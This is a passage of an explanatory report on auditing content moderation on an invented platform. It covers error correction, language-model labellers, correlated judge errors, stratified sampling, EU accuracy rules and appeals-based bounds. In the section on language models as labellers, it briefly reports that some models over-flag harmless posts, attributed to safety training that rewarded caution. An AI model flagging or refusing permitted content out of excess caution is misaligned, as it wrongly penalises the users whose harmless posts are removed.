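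The correction is small here, but it depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.99, the same measured 6% would mean a true rate of 2.3%, and the platform would pass. The auditors can get a good estimate of specificity by having senior experts relabel a random part of the sample from scratch. Suppose the experts confirm 100 correct removals and find that the procedure had marked one of them as wrong. That suggests a specificity of 0.99, but the 95% confidence interval for specificity allows a true error rate anywhere from 0.7% to 6.6%. With 1,000 correct removals and 10 mistakes, the range narrows to between 4.7% and 6.2%. These ranges leave out the uncertainty from sensitivity and from the sample itself, and Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes all three sources.

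Lee and colleagues show that auditors can measure a labeller's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them when the true error rate changes, provided the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where they didn't. The language model Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The sum of its sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. That quantity is the denominator of the correction formula, so a small value greatly magnifies any error in the numerator. One comparison that reused the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

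The same thing could happen between languages. Suppose the measured rate in a smaller language is 8%, and its reviewers mislabel 5% of correct removals, compared with 1% platform-wide. The corrected rate is 7.9% using the platform-wide figures but 3.5% using that language's own.

### Language models as labellers

Experts have time to label only a limited number of posts in an audit, so platforms are turning to language models. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI "to help us better measure the prevalence of violating content", and that its next reports would reflect this. In the overview of the report that followed, Meta credited language models with closing enforcement gaps and so lowering the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, but did not say whether AI had labelled the samples used to measure that prevalence.

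Pinterest has published much more. It used to measure prevalence by the majority vote of three human reviewers, and Tian and colleagues report that switching to a language model cut the cost more than thirtyfold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compares several labellers with expert answers in two policy areas, called A and B. The table gives each labeller's difference, in percentage points, from a single trained, non-expert human reviewer.

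| Labeller | Violating posts recognised, A | Harmless posts flagged, A | Violating posts recognised, B | Harmless posts flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three humans | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

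GPT-5.4 flagged too little and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged too much, each compared with one human. Some older models also flagged too little and others too much. Kath and colleagues report that researchers traced the under-flagging to training data with few abusive examples and the over-flagging to safety training that rewarded caution.

Whether flagging too little or too much does more damage depends on what the audit measures. Most removed posts do break the rule, so a model that flags too little will call many correct removals wrong. If Claude Opus 4.6's 14-point shortfall carried over to the invented platform, it would add about 130,000 correct removals to the October count of wrongful removals. Gemini's extra flagging in area A would hide fewer than 2,000 removals that really were wrongful.

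For posts left up, almost all of them harmless, false flags distort the results more than missed violations do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, and a labeller recognises 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured prevalence will be nearly double the true figure. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to avoid false flags. Prompts tuned this way could be a poor choice for auditing removals.

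Changing only the prompt's wording can turn a model that misses more violations than a human reviewer into one that flags more harmless posts. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 on adult content with two prompts. With the prompt designed to minimise false flags, it recognised 10.3 percentage points fewer of the violating posts than a single human reviewer. With a more balanced prompt, it recognised 13.5 points more than the reviewer but also flagged 16.5 points more of the harmless posts. Its overall accuracy with the balanced prompt was only 0.9 points above the reviewer's, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in the kinds of errors it made.

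Pinterest tested its own system and published only differences from its human baseline, so outsiders can't use its figures in the correction formula. The results are good evidence that models and prompts vary a lot, but weaker evidence of how well any of them would label harassment. An auditor should treat each combination of model version and prompt as a new reviewer with unknown error rates. Pinterest does something similar by launching a model-based measurement only if the model's results are close enough to a three-person majority vote, then continuing to send a random part of each day's sample to humans. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an unchanged set of posts, so that any shift in the results points to a technical fault.

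### Shared blind spots

Averages over a test set can look fine even if the labeller makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. If the invented platform's moderation and audit models both used the guideline about whereabouts, the audit model would approve all 40,000 removals of friendly posts. It could find at most the other 16,000 wrongful removals, or 1.6%, so the platform would appear to be within budget. The correction formula wouldn't help if the test items included no such friendly posts, or if the experts who labelled them used the same guideline. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a misreading shared by the system, the audit and the appeals team inflates measured precision and suppresses the reversals that might have exposed it.

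Using several models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two AI responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten small open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompts) had an average error correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

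More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was lower than their average accuracy of 71%. These tasks aren't content moderation, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it would be rash to assume moderation is an exception.

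It is less clear whether an auditor gains much by choosing a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlation between models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the leading models they tested. The correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing strong models with weaker open-weight ones did add independent evidence. Using a different kind of AI judge, such as a "decision model", may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

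Auditors can catch some mistakes without knowing the right answer by looking for contradictions. If a model labels a post as harassment but approves a paraphrase of it, at least one label is probably wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check misses errors that models share and apply consistently, because they produce no contradictions. For example, a model that always labels posts mentioning someone's whereabouts as harassment would pass.

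The invented platform's auditors should therefore have experts label a random subset of the October sample using only the public rule, without seeing the guideline or the models' answers. The subset must include removals that every model approved.

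## Estimating wrong removals and missed violations from samples

With the rule frozen and the labelling procedure tested, the invented platform's auditors can estimate how often its moderation system was wrong in October. They need a sample of removed posts to estimate precision and a sample of posts left up to estimate recall. The second sample takes far more work, because violations are rare among the posts that a platform leaves up.

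### Wrongful removals

The auditors pick 2,000 of the 1,000,000 removals at random, giving each the same chance of selection. Once the experts have settled the disputed cases, 120 of the 2,000 turn out to be wrong. That is 6%, so the auditors estimate that precision is 94% and that 60,000 of the month's removals were wrongful.

A different random draw would have given a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

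margin = 1.96 × √(share wrong × share correct / sample size) = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01

The error rate is therefore about 5% to 7%, precision is about 93% to 95%, and the platform made between 50,000 and 70,000 wrongful removals. If the auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true rate. Even 50,000 is far above the error budget of 30,000, so the platform has failed. Correcting for labelling mistakes, with the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.99 assumed earlier, lowers the estimate to about 56,000 and doesn't change the result.

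The margin of error hardly depends on how many posts the platform removed, so 2,000 labels would be about as informative for a platform with ten million removals. A result closer to the 3% budget would require more labels. If 3.5% of the sample had been wrong, the range would have been 2.7% to 4.3%, which includes the budget. The auditors would have needed about 5,200 labels to reduce the margin to half a percentage point.

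Agarwal and colleagues warn that the simple formula's ranges are too narrow when errors are rare (precision near 99%) and the sample is of moderate size. Suppose auditors find 2 wrongful removals among 200. The formula gives an upper limit of 2.4%, which is within a 3% error budget, but it also gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible. An exact binomial calculation, which works from the probability of finding so few errors, gives a range of 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true rate could exceed the budget.

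A sample of the whole month also contains very few posts from any small group. If 2% of the removals are in one smaller language, only about 40 of the 2,000 sampled will be, and if 10 of those are wrong, the true error rate for the language could be anywhere from 13% to 41%. An extra sample of 400 removals in that language would cut the margin of error to about four percentage points. To combine these posts with the main sample, the auditors have to weight each language by its real share of removals. Otherwise, if 100 of the 400 were wrong, the combined total of 220 errors in 2,400 would give a platform-wide error rate of 9%, which is too high because the language would supply 18% of the sample but only 2% of removals.

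### Meta's precision figures

Meta estimates precision from relabelled samples in much the same way. The samples cover several languages and most of its enforcement actions.

Meta changed its enforcement in January 2025 to make fewer mistakes and released its first results late that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that the company counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

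Meta counted about one in ten of its removals as wrong. Because it removed less than 1% of posts, those mistakes affected less than 0.1% of everything users posted. The invented platform removed 0.2% of October's 501 million posts, and 6% of those removals were wrong, so it wrongly removed 0.012% of all posts, or about one in 8,000. That share would halve if users posted twice as many harmless photographs, although just as many people would wrongly lose a post. The share is a reasonable estimate of how likely a user's next post is to be removed by mistake, but a poor measure of how carefully the platform removes posts.

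Meta counts false positives separately for each type of harm and then adds them up, so each type gets its proper weight, as each language should in the example above. Where a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group. This is sensible for a global total but risky for a small category with unusual problems. If the hypothetical platform applied its overall 6% error rate to the 20,000 removals in the smaller language, it would count 1,200 mistakes there, even if a quarter of the removals, or 5,000, were actually wrong.

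For Instagram, the 92% precision that Meta reported for mid-2026 is a clear improvement, from as many as 13 wrongful removals in every 100 to about 8. Facebook's precision, now about 91%, may not have changed, since the earlier figure of "more than 90%" could already have meant 91%. Averages over months can also hide short failures, such as the bug that briefly doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025.

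### Missed violations

The invented platform left 500 million posts up in October, and the auditors have to estimate how many of them are harassment. A simple random sample would be expensive to label. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated that if 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rule, auditors would have to label about 96,000 posts to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, and about 384,000 to estimate it to within a tenth.

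Stratified sampling reduces the work. The auditors divide the posts into groups (strata) by how likely they are to break the rule, sample each group separately, and multiply the violation rate in each sample by the size of its group. The harassment classifier has already scored every post, so the auditors use its scores to form a high group (above 0.50), a middle group (0.10 to 0.50) and a low group (below 0.10). A veiled call to harass that scored 0.40 would be in the middle group.

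| Score group | Posts left up | Posts sampled | Violations found | Violation rate | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 million | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 250,000 |
| Middle | 45 million | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 225,000 |
| Low | 450 million | 4,000 | 1 | 0.025% | 112,500 |
| Total | 500 million | 8,000 | 111 | | 587,500 |

The auditors must multiply the violation rate in each score range by the number of posts in that range, because a quarter of the sample came from the 1% of posts with the highest scores. Without this step, the 111 violations in 8,000 posts give a rate of 1.4%, which would imply 6.9 million misses, nearly twelve times too many.

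Recall compares these misses with the correct removals, which the first sample put at 94% of 1,000,000:

recall = correct removals / (correct removals + misses) = 940,000 / (940,000 + 587,500) ≈ 62%

So the platform removed roughly three in five of the posts that broke its harassment rule. A simple random sample of 8,000 posts would have contained only about nine violations, and its margin of error for the number of missed violations would have been about 40% wider than the stratified sample's. The auditors would have had to label about 16,000 randomly chosen posts to match the stratified sample's precision.

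The most efficient way to divide the 8,000 labels is to sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by √(rate × (1 − rate)), a measure of how much its posts vary. For October, that means about 770 labels in the high group, 2,230 in the middle and 5,000 in the low group, which would have made the margin about 6% narrower. Auditors don't know the rates beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each group and using the results to divide the remaining labels among the groups. They tested several designs on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The best needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, while the worst saved none.

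### The problem of the low-scoring posts

The single violation in the low group represents 112,500 posts, and the sample could easily have contained none or two. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 4,000, 37% of samples this size would contain no violations, which would put estimated recall at 66%, and 18% would contain two, which would put it at 57%.

An exact 95% range for the low group runs from about 3,000 to about 627,000 misses. If the other two estimates are right, recall could be from 46% to 66%. The simple formula would again have given a lower limit below zero, and its upper limit of 333,000 would have left out nearly half of the exact range. The middle group's estimate is also uncertain, since 10 violations in 2,000 are compatible with anything from 108,000 to 413,000 misses. These samples could not show whether the platform had met a recall target of, say, 60%.

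A larger sample of low-scoring posts would help most. If 40,000 labeled posts included 10 violations, uncertainty about the low-scoring group alone would leave recall between 58% and 64%. Few platforms will pay experts to read 40,000 posts when almost all are harmless, so auditors may want a language model to do the first reading. If the model wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless posts, experts would have about 40 false alarms to check alongside the 10 real violations, which they could do in an afternoon. They would still need to check a sample of the posts the model did not flag, to estimate how many violations it had missed.

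Wei and colleagues explain that sorting posts with the classifier being audited doesn't bias the estimate, because the auditors sample every group and people supply the labels. A poor classifier only makes the estimate less certain. But this uncertainty is greatest for the violations that the classifier handles worst. If it scores veiled threats near zero, almost all of them will be among the 450 million low-scoring posts, and a sample of 4,000 may not include one. The auditors can sort the low-scoring group again with a different model, preferably one trained on other data, and take more of their sample from the posts it flags.

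### Weighting by views

All the estimates so far count posts, whereas Facebook and Pinterest measure prevalence by views. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a platform misses one threat seen by a million people and 1,000 insults each seen by ten people. The threat is one of 1,001 missed posts but accounts for 99% of the views.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues estimate view-based prevalence daily. Their system gives each post its own chance of selection, roughly in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score, rather than dividing posts into a few groups. To correct for the unequal chances, the calculation gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be selected. If two posts each have 1,000 views and risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is nine times as likely to enter the sample and counts a ninth as much when it does. The system adds a small constant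 to every score so that no post's chance is zero, and gives posts without a score the day's median score.

For the same number of labels, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples weighted by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which including the risk score narrowed the 95% range by about 46% and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the range almost three times as wide as the plain score did, because the rare low-scoring violation that entered the sample then carried a very large weight. When they made the scores less reliable, the ranges widened by up to 63% but the estimates stayed correct on average, which supports the argument that a bad classifier makes a well-designed sample less precise without biasing it.

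View-based prevalence also doesn't measure how exposure is spread across users. If 1% of views go to harassment, every user may have seen a little of it or a few users may have seen a great deal. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post, but leave the method for later work.

Recall is harder to weight by views than prevalence is. A post that software removes within seconds has almost no views, so it would add almost nothing to a view-weighted count of successes, and nobody knows how many people would have seen it had it stayed up. It is usually better for auditors to report recall by posts and prevalence by views.

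### "Accuracy" in European law

The DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In statistics, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave a post alone. On the invented platform, 647,500 of 501 million decisions were wrong, so its accuracy was 99.87%. It would still have been 99.7% if the platform had removed nothing.

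Wei and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a deliberately crude filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words. About 6% of the comments in their test data were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless.

They therefore argue that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall. They rely partly on the EU's AI Act, which uses the same word and grew out of expert guidelines. A footnote in those guidelines allows other measures where they fit better, but a footnote to guidelines for a different law is weak support. Their argument from fundamental rights is stronger. Each wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and each discriminatory post left up is a failure to protect someone else from discrimination. Precision reflects the first kind of harm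 and recall the second, whereas a single accuracy figure doesn't show which harm the platform has chosen to risk. The argument fits hate speech better than spam, where a missed post rarely threatens anyone's rights.

The European Commission has since adopted much of this interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues report that the Commission's 2024 reporting template asks for "accuracy, precision and recall" for content that software removes, and for how these figures were calculated. Platforms can still choose how to measure recall. If software alone made 600,000 of the invented platform's 940,000 correct removals, its recall would be 39%, compared with 62% for the whole system. Wei and colleagues point out that a platform could also measure recall over all visible content or only over posts that users had reported, and the results could differ widely.

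To show that recall reporting is affordable, researchers estimated recall for personal attacks on six Reddit forums in December 2022 by labelling about 400 visible comments from each. Recall ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers lacked complete records of the removed comments and assumed that every removal was a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in ten of their removals had been a personal attack, recall there would have been about a third. This is good evidence that outsiders can estimate missed violations at low cost, but a platform would also need to sample its removals.

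### An audit with both samples

Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, publishes its moderation decisions as they happen, so outsiders can sample flagged posts and missed violations. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's default moderation service applied to posts in 2025. Most of these labels, such as "porn", "threat" and "rude", make the app hide a post or cover it with a warning unless the user has chosen otherwise.

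To estimate precision, the researchers judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, about 111 for each of nine kinds of harm. To estimate recall, they judged 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network. Two researchers marked each post safe or unsafe, and a third broke ties. The first two agreed on 91% of posts, with a kappa of 0.80. The researchers judged 83.7% of the labelled posts unsafe, which is the estimated precision. In the random sample they found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, for an estimated recall of 22%.

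The precision figure weights the nine labels equally, although "porn" makes up 71% of the labels Bluesky applied and "rude" makes up 2%. In the sample, "porn" was right every time and "rude" about half the time. Weighting each label's precision by how often Bluesky used it gives about 95%. Equal samples were a good choice for comparing labels, but the higher figure is the better estimate of the share of labelled posts that deserved some label. Neither figure shows whether Bluesky picked the right label, because the researchers scored only whether a post was unsafe.

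Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been correct decisions, because the researchers read replies without the posts they answered, which Bluesky's moderators could presumably see. The researchers agreed with 90.9% of the labels on original posts but only 71.5% of those on replies, and nearly all the "rude" posts were replies.

The paper's recall estimate of 0.222 is too uncertain to justify three decimal places. Bluesky caught 6 of 27 violations, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 42%. The breakdown by category is more informative, with Bluesky catching 6 of the 10 posts in categories that it mostly labels automatically, such as sexual images, and none of the 17 in categories that depend more on people. Moderators generally see only what someone reports, so low recall in those categories is plausible, though 17 posts are too few to measure it.

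Singh and colleagues then looked for missed images. They took 336 labelled posts with an image and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran Bluesky's published rules on these lookalikes, and the rules flagged 47. The researchers judged 36 of the remaining 289 unsafe. In 22 of these cases, the image model had scored a relevant category at 0.55 or more, but below the threshold for a label. In the other 14, it had given a high score to a category that no Bluesky rule used. Because the researchers chose lookalikes of known violations, the 36 can't be used to estimate recall, but they can help identify specific repairs, which the random sample of 27 violations could not.

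### The proactive rate and the 2021 leak

In October 2021, two figures about hate speech on Facebook seemed to conflict. Facebook's head of integrity wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) that, of the hate speech the company removed, software had found over 97% before any user reported it. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower*, an internal study copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee, estimated that Facebook might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. Euronews (2021) quoted the same estimates.

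Both figures can be right, because the 97% is a proactive rate and the 3–5% is closer to recall. If users posted 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 40, of which software found 39 first, the proactive rate would be 97.5% and recall would be 4%. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies' policies, compared the leaked estimate with an earlier proactive rate of 95%. It agreed that the two rates did not technically conflict, but saw them as part of a long-standing strategy of obscuring information.

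The leaked figure also needs careful interpretation, because "as little as" marks the low end of an estimate. Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports more specifically that the removed posts had generated 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them would add nothing to that percentage, so Facebook could have removed a higher share of hateful posts.

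Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked readers to judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of views that contain hate speech. That share was about 0.05%, roughly half what it had been three quarters earlier. Rosen also said that Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal to protect people who describe or condemn hate speech, and that it showed doubtful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. Recall based on removals doesn't account for this reduced distribution, which is a fair objection to relying on it alone.

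But prevalence can be low even when recall is very low, because most posts are harmless with or without moderation. Missed harassment makes up 0.12% of the posts the invented platform left up. If the platform had removed only 5% of the harassing posts instead of 62%, the figure would have been 0.29%.

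## Checking the estimates against appeals and user reports

Based on the October sample, about 6% of removals on the invented platform were wrongful, twice the error budget. Users also appealed some of the same removals and won. These appeals give the platform evidence that doesn't depend on the sample, which is useful if the moderation team objects that the sample was unrepresentative or that the experts were too strict.

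Appeals can't replace the sample. Suppose users appealed 100,000 of October's 1,000,000 removals and the platform restored 47,000 posts. The 47% success rate may overstate the share of all removals that were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they are in the right. Dividing the 47,000 restored posts by all removals gives 4.7%, which is probably too low, because many people who wrongly lose a post never appeal.

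Agarwal and colleagues instead treat the number of reversals as a minimum count of the platform's mistakes. If the platform has conceded 47,000 mistakes, it made at least 47,000, no matter who appealed or why. Their paper proves what such counts imply but reports no platform data, so nobody yet knows how often the method would detect that a real platform is missing its target.

### Testing the error budget with two counts

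If the second reviewer used the same evidence, version of the rule and bar for removal as the first, and was right, then every reversed removal was wrongful. If each reversal also undid a different October removal, there were at least as many wrongful removals in October as reversals.

Some reversals don't concede a real error. A reviewer may restore a post by mistake, or as a favour to an upset user. If e is the share of such reversals, then:

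wrongful removals ≥ (1 − e) × reversals

Dividing both sides by the number of removals gives a minimum for the error rate. The platform has therefore missed its target if:

(1 − e) × reversals / removals > error budget

If every reversal was a real concession, the left side is 47,000 / 1,000,000, or 4.7%, against a budget of 3%. Setting the two sides equal shows how large e would have to be to undo this finding:

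e = 1 − (error budget × removals / reversals) = 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 ≈ 36.2%

The finding fails if more than 36.2% of the reversals, about 17,000, were not real concessions. This margin is wide, but the number could exceed it. For example, a sympathetic reviewer might restore posts in which targets of abuse quoted the abuse to complain about it, even though the public rule bans such posts. October's removals included 30,000 of them, and the finding would fail if reviewers restored a little over 17,000.

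Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing the break-even figure and letting readers judge whether e could be that high. Auditors who want a firmer answer can have experts review a random sample of granted appeals again, without telling them how the appeals were decided. If the experts find that 60 of 400 restored posts did break the rule, e is about 15%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 18%, and the minimum error rate is still 3.9%. An average e across all the platform's rules wouldn't be good enough, because reviewers may be more lenient about harassment than about spam.

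The test can also give an early warning. The number of October's removals that are reversed can only rise, so a partial count is a valid minimum, and auditors can check it every day without the bias that comes from stopping a sample at a convenient moment. The DSA gives users six months to complain, but the invented platform would exceed its budget once 30,000 reversals had arrived, which is 64% of the eventual total. If the eventual total were 150,000, the first 20% would be enough.

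The platform needs to have set the 3% figure before seeing October's results and intended it to apply to that month. If 3% was a long-run average or a goal, the test shows only that October was worse than that.

### Which reversals count

When the test finds a breach, auditors should first suspect the records. Agarwal and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the reversals and the removals describe different sets of posts. Several ordinary bookkeeping habits can create a false finding:

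- The count may include reversals from another period. If the platform counts everything it restored in October, the total includes posts it removed in August. Meta's *Restored content* warns that quarterly restorations can't be compared directly with the same quarter's removals for this reason.
- Some reversals may come from another enforcement path. Meta also counts a post as restored when it lifts a warning screen, although the post was never down.
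- Bulk restorations may look like appeals in the log. After one successful appeal Meta may restore every copy of a post, and it also restores posts whose links it once thought malicious and now considers safe, which concedes no mistake.
- Appeal reviewers may apply a more lenient standard than moderators, so that many reversals show only a difference in caution.
- Reviewers may have restored some posts because of new evidence from users, which doesn't show that the original removals were wrong.

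Any of these could change the result. If 20,000 of the invented platform's 47,000 reversals came from engineers restoring everything a faulty filter had removed, nobody would have judged those posts one by one, so the auditors couldn't count them as wrongful removals, though many may have been. Excluding them would leave 27,000 reversals, or 2.7%, and the auditors would have no finding to report.

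The auditors therefore have to trace each reversal to one removal in the October set. Platforms may find this difficult. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' DSA reports for late 2025 with the statements of reasons the platforms had sent to a public EU database. Both sources should give the same number of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own rules. Facebook's totals were fairly close, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported 30 million such actions, but the database held only 170,000. For the same number of reversals, YouTube's reversal rate would be more than 170 times as high using the database total as using the reported one.

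The moderation team can still dispute a finding, but the dispute would be about whether two sets of records match, which people can settle by inspecting them. If they don't match, the auditors have found a different problem, because the platform can't say which posts its published precision describes.

### A ceiling on recall

User reports do for missed violations what appeals do for wrongful removals. Suppose the platform left up 140,000 harassing posts in October and removed them later, after users reported them and reviewers agreed that they broke the rule. None of them is among the month's 1,000,000 removals, and each counts once however many people reported it. The platform therefore missed at least 140,000 violations, which limits how high recall can be:

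recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

The exact number of correct removals is unknown, but if the 47,000 reversed removals were all mistakes, it is at most 1,000,000 minus 47,000, or 953,000. With 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is therefore at most 953,000 / (953,000 + 140,000), or about 87.2%. Even if every removal had been correct, recall would be at most 87.7%. A platform that had promised 95% recall would have broken that promise unless at least about 64% of the confirmed misses were not real misses.

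The sample's estimate of 940,000 correct removals may be too low, so using it here could put the ceiling on recall below the true recall. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses 5 violations, so its recall is 100/105, or 95.2%. If a sample put precision at 95%, the formula would give a ceiling of 95 / (95 + 5), or 95%.

The count of removals must also include every way the platform takes down harassment. Suppose the platform removed another 500,000 harassing posts by suspending the accounts behind them, and logged those removals separately. The correct ceiling would then be about 91%, and 87% would be too low. Agarwal and colleagues call this requirement the main weakness of the recall result, because large platforms usually remove harassment in several ways.

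For the invented platform, the ceiling adds little to the sample, which put recall at 62%, with a range of 46% to 66%. The ceiling could help more with rules or languages where labeling thousands of harmless posts is too expensive, but it may be far above the true recall there too. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU in the first half of that year. It lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and other unpaid content, and 190,252 items that Facebook took down only after a user complained that it had left them up. Even if those counts met all the conditions, they would show only that recall was no higher than about 99%.

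Meta's *Proactive rate* gives an almost identical formula, dividing what the company found before any user reported it by everything it acted on. If the user-reported removals were correct, the proactive rate is roughly an upper limit on the share of violations that Meta's own detection catches, so the rate can be high even when recall is very low.

### Why an alarm based on the audit fails

Checking whether reversals on appeal exceed the largest number of wrongful removals consistent with the sample can fail to show that a platform is over its error budget. The October sample's upper limit was 7%, or 70,000 posts. The 47,000 reversals were well below that, so the check would raise no alarm, even though the platform had made about twice as many mistakes as its budget permits.

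Now suppose the number of posts wrongly removed doubles to 120,000, and users win 94,000 appeals. In a new sample of 2,000 removals, about 12% would be wrong, with an upper limit of about 13.4%, or 134,000 posts. The alarm still doesn't go off, because the limit has risen along with the errors.

Agarwal and colleagues, who say they built this check first, prove that it can't detect bad moderation. Once auditors have excluded reversals made without conceding an error, the remaining reversals can't outnumber the wrongful removals. They can therefore exceed the sample's upper limit only if the true number of wrongful removals does too. The true number exceeds the upper limit of a properly calculated 95% range at most 2.5% of the time. So if the measurements are sound, the check has at most a 2.5% chance of signaling a problem, whether 1% or 50% of removals are wrong.

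When the alarm does go off, the measurement is probably wrong. Suppose the auditors had used a language model to label the sample under the faulty guideline about a target's whereabouts. They would have estimated an error rate of about 1.6%, with an upper limit of about 2.2%, or 22,000 posts. The 47,000 reversals would exceed that limit and set off the alarm. The auditors would then know that something was wrong with either their labels or their count of reversals, but not which. If they ran the check on 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%.

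The alarm is therefore a useful check on the audit, as long as nobody takes the absence of an alarm as evidence that moderation is working well. The earlier test does measure moderation against a target, because the platform set the 3% limit in advance and the limit stays the same when errors increase.

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose the platform had reversed only 20,000 removals, or 2%. That is below the budget, but the test doesn't measure errors among the removals that users didn't appeal. The true error rate could be 2% or 20%, and only a sample can narrow that range.

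Agarwal and colleagues want auditors to record such a result as "no finding", and to use a separate label, "uninformative", where the test had no real chance of finding anything. If users could appeal only 25,000 of the 1,000,000 removals, reversals could never exceed 2.5% of removals, so even very bad moderation would stay within a 3% budget. Auditors should fix the boundary between the two labels before they see the data. A platform then can't claim to pass everywhere by setting a lax budget, because with a budget of 10%, every slice in which users can appeal fewer than a tenth of the removals becomes uninformative.

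The platform controls much of what the test depends on. Meta's *Appealed content*, last updated in 2022, explains that the company offered no appeal for violations with extreme safety concerns and might not review every appeal in busy periods. A platform can also grant fewer appeals. If the invented platform had refused half of the 47,000 appeals it granted, it would have reversed 23,500 removals, or 2.35%, and the test would have found no problem, even though moderation was no better and thousands more users had permanently lost harmless posts.

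This can also happen when no one intends to hide errors. If appeal reviewers had followed the faulty guideline, they would have upheld the removal of all 40,000 friendly posts about someone's whereabouts. That would have left at most 16,000 genuine reversals, too few to exceed the budget. Auditors should ask for an explanation whenever reversals fall, rather than assume that moderation has improved.

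Refusing users' complaints about content left up has a similar effect on the recall ceiling. In 2024 and 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, sent five large platforms reports of 301 items that its lawyers considered illegal. It often complained when a platform refused to remove an item. According to HateAid's *Rights without reach*, the share of these complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, and on Facebook from 37.5% to 6%. HateAid notes that the change at Meta coincided with the company's loosening of its content rules in January 2025.

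HateAid chose the items by hand and judged them by the law rather than each platform's rules, so its results can't show that recall fell. But when a platform rejects more complaints, it confirms fewer misses, which raises the estimated upper limit on its recall.

Awkward reporting forms could have the same effect. HateAid counted five clicks to report a threat under Facebook's own rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the DSA. A test based on complaints gives less protection to people who find these procedures hard to use.

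### Appeals and outside disputes in the EU

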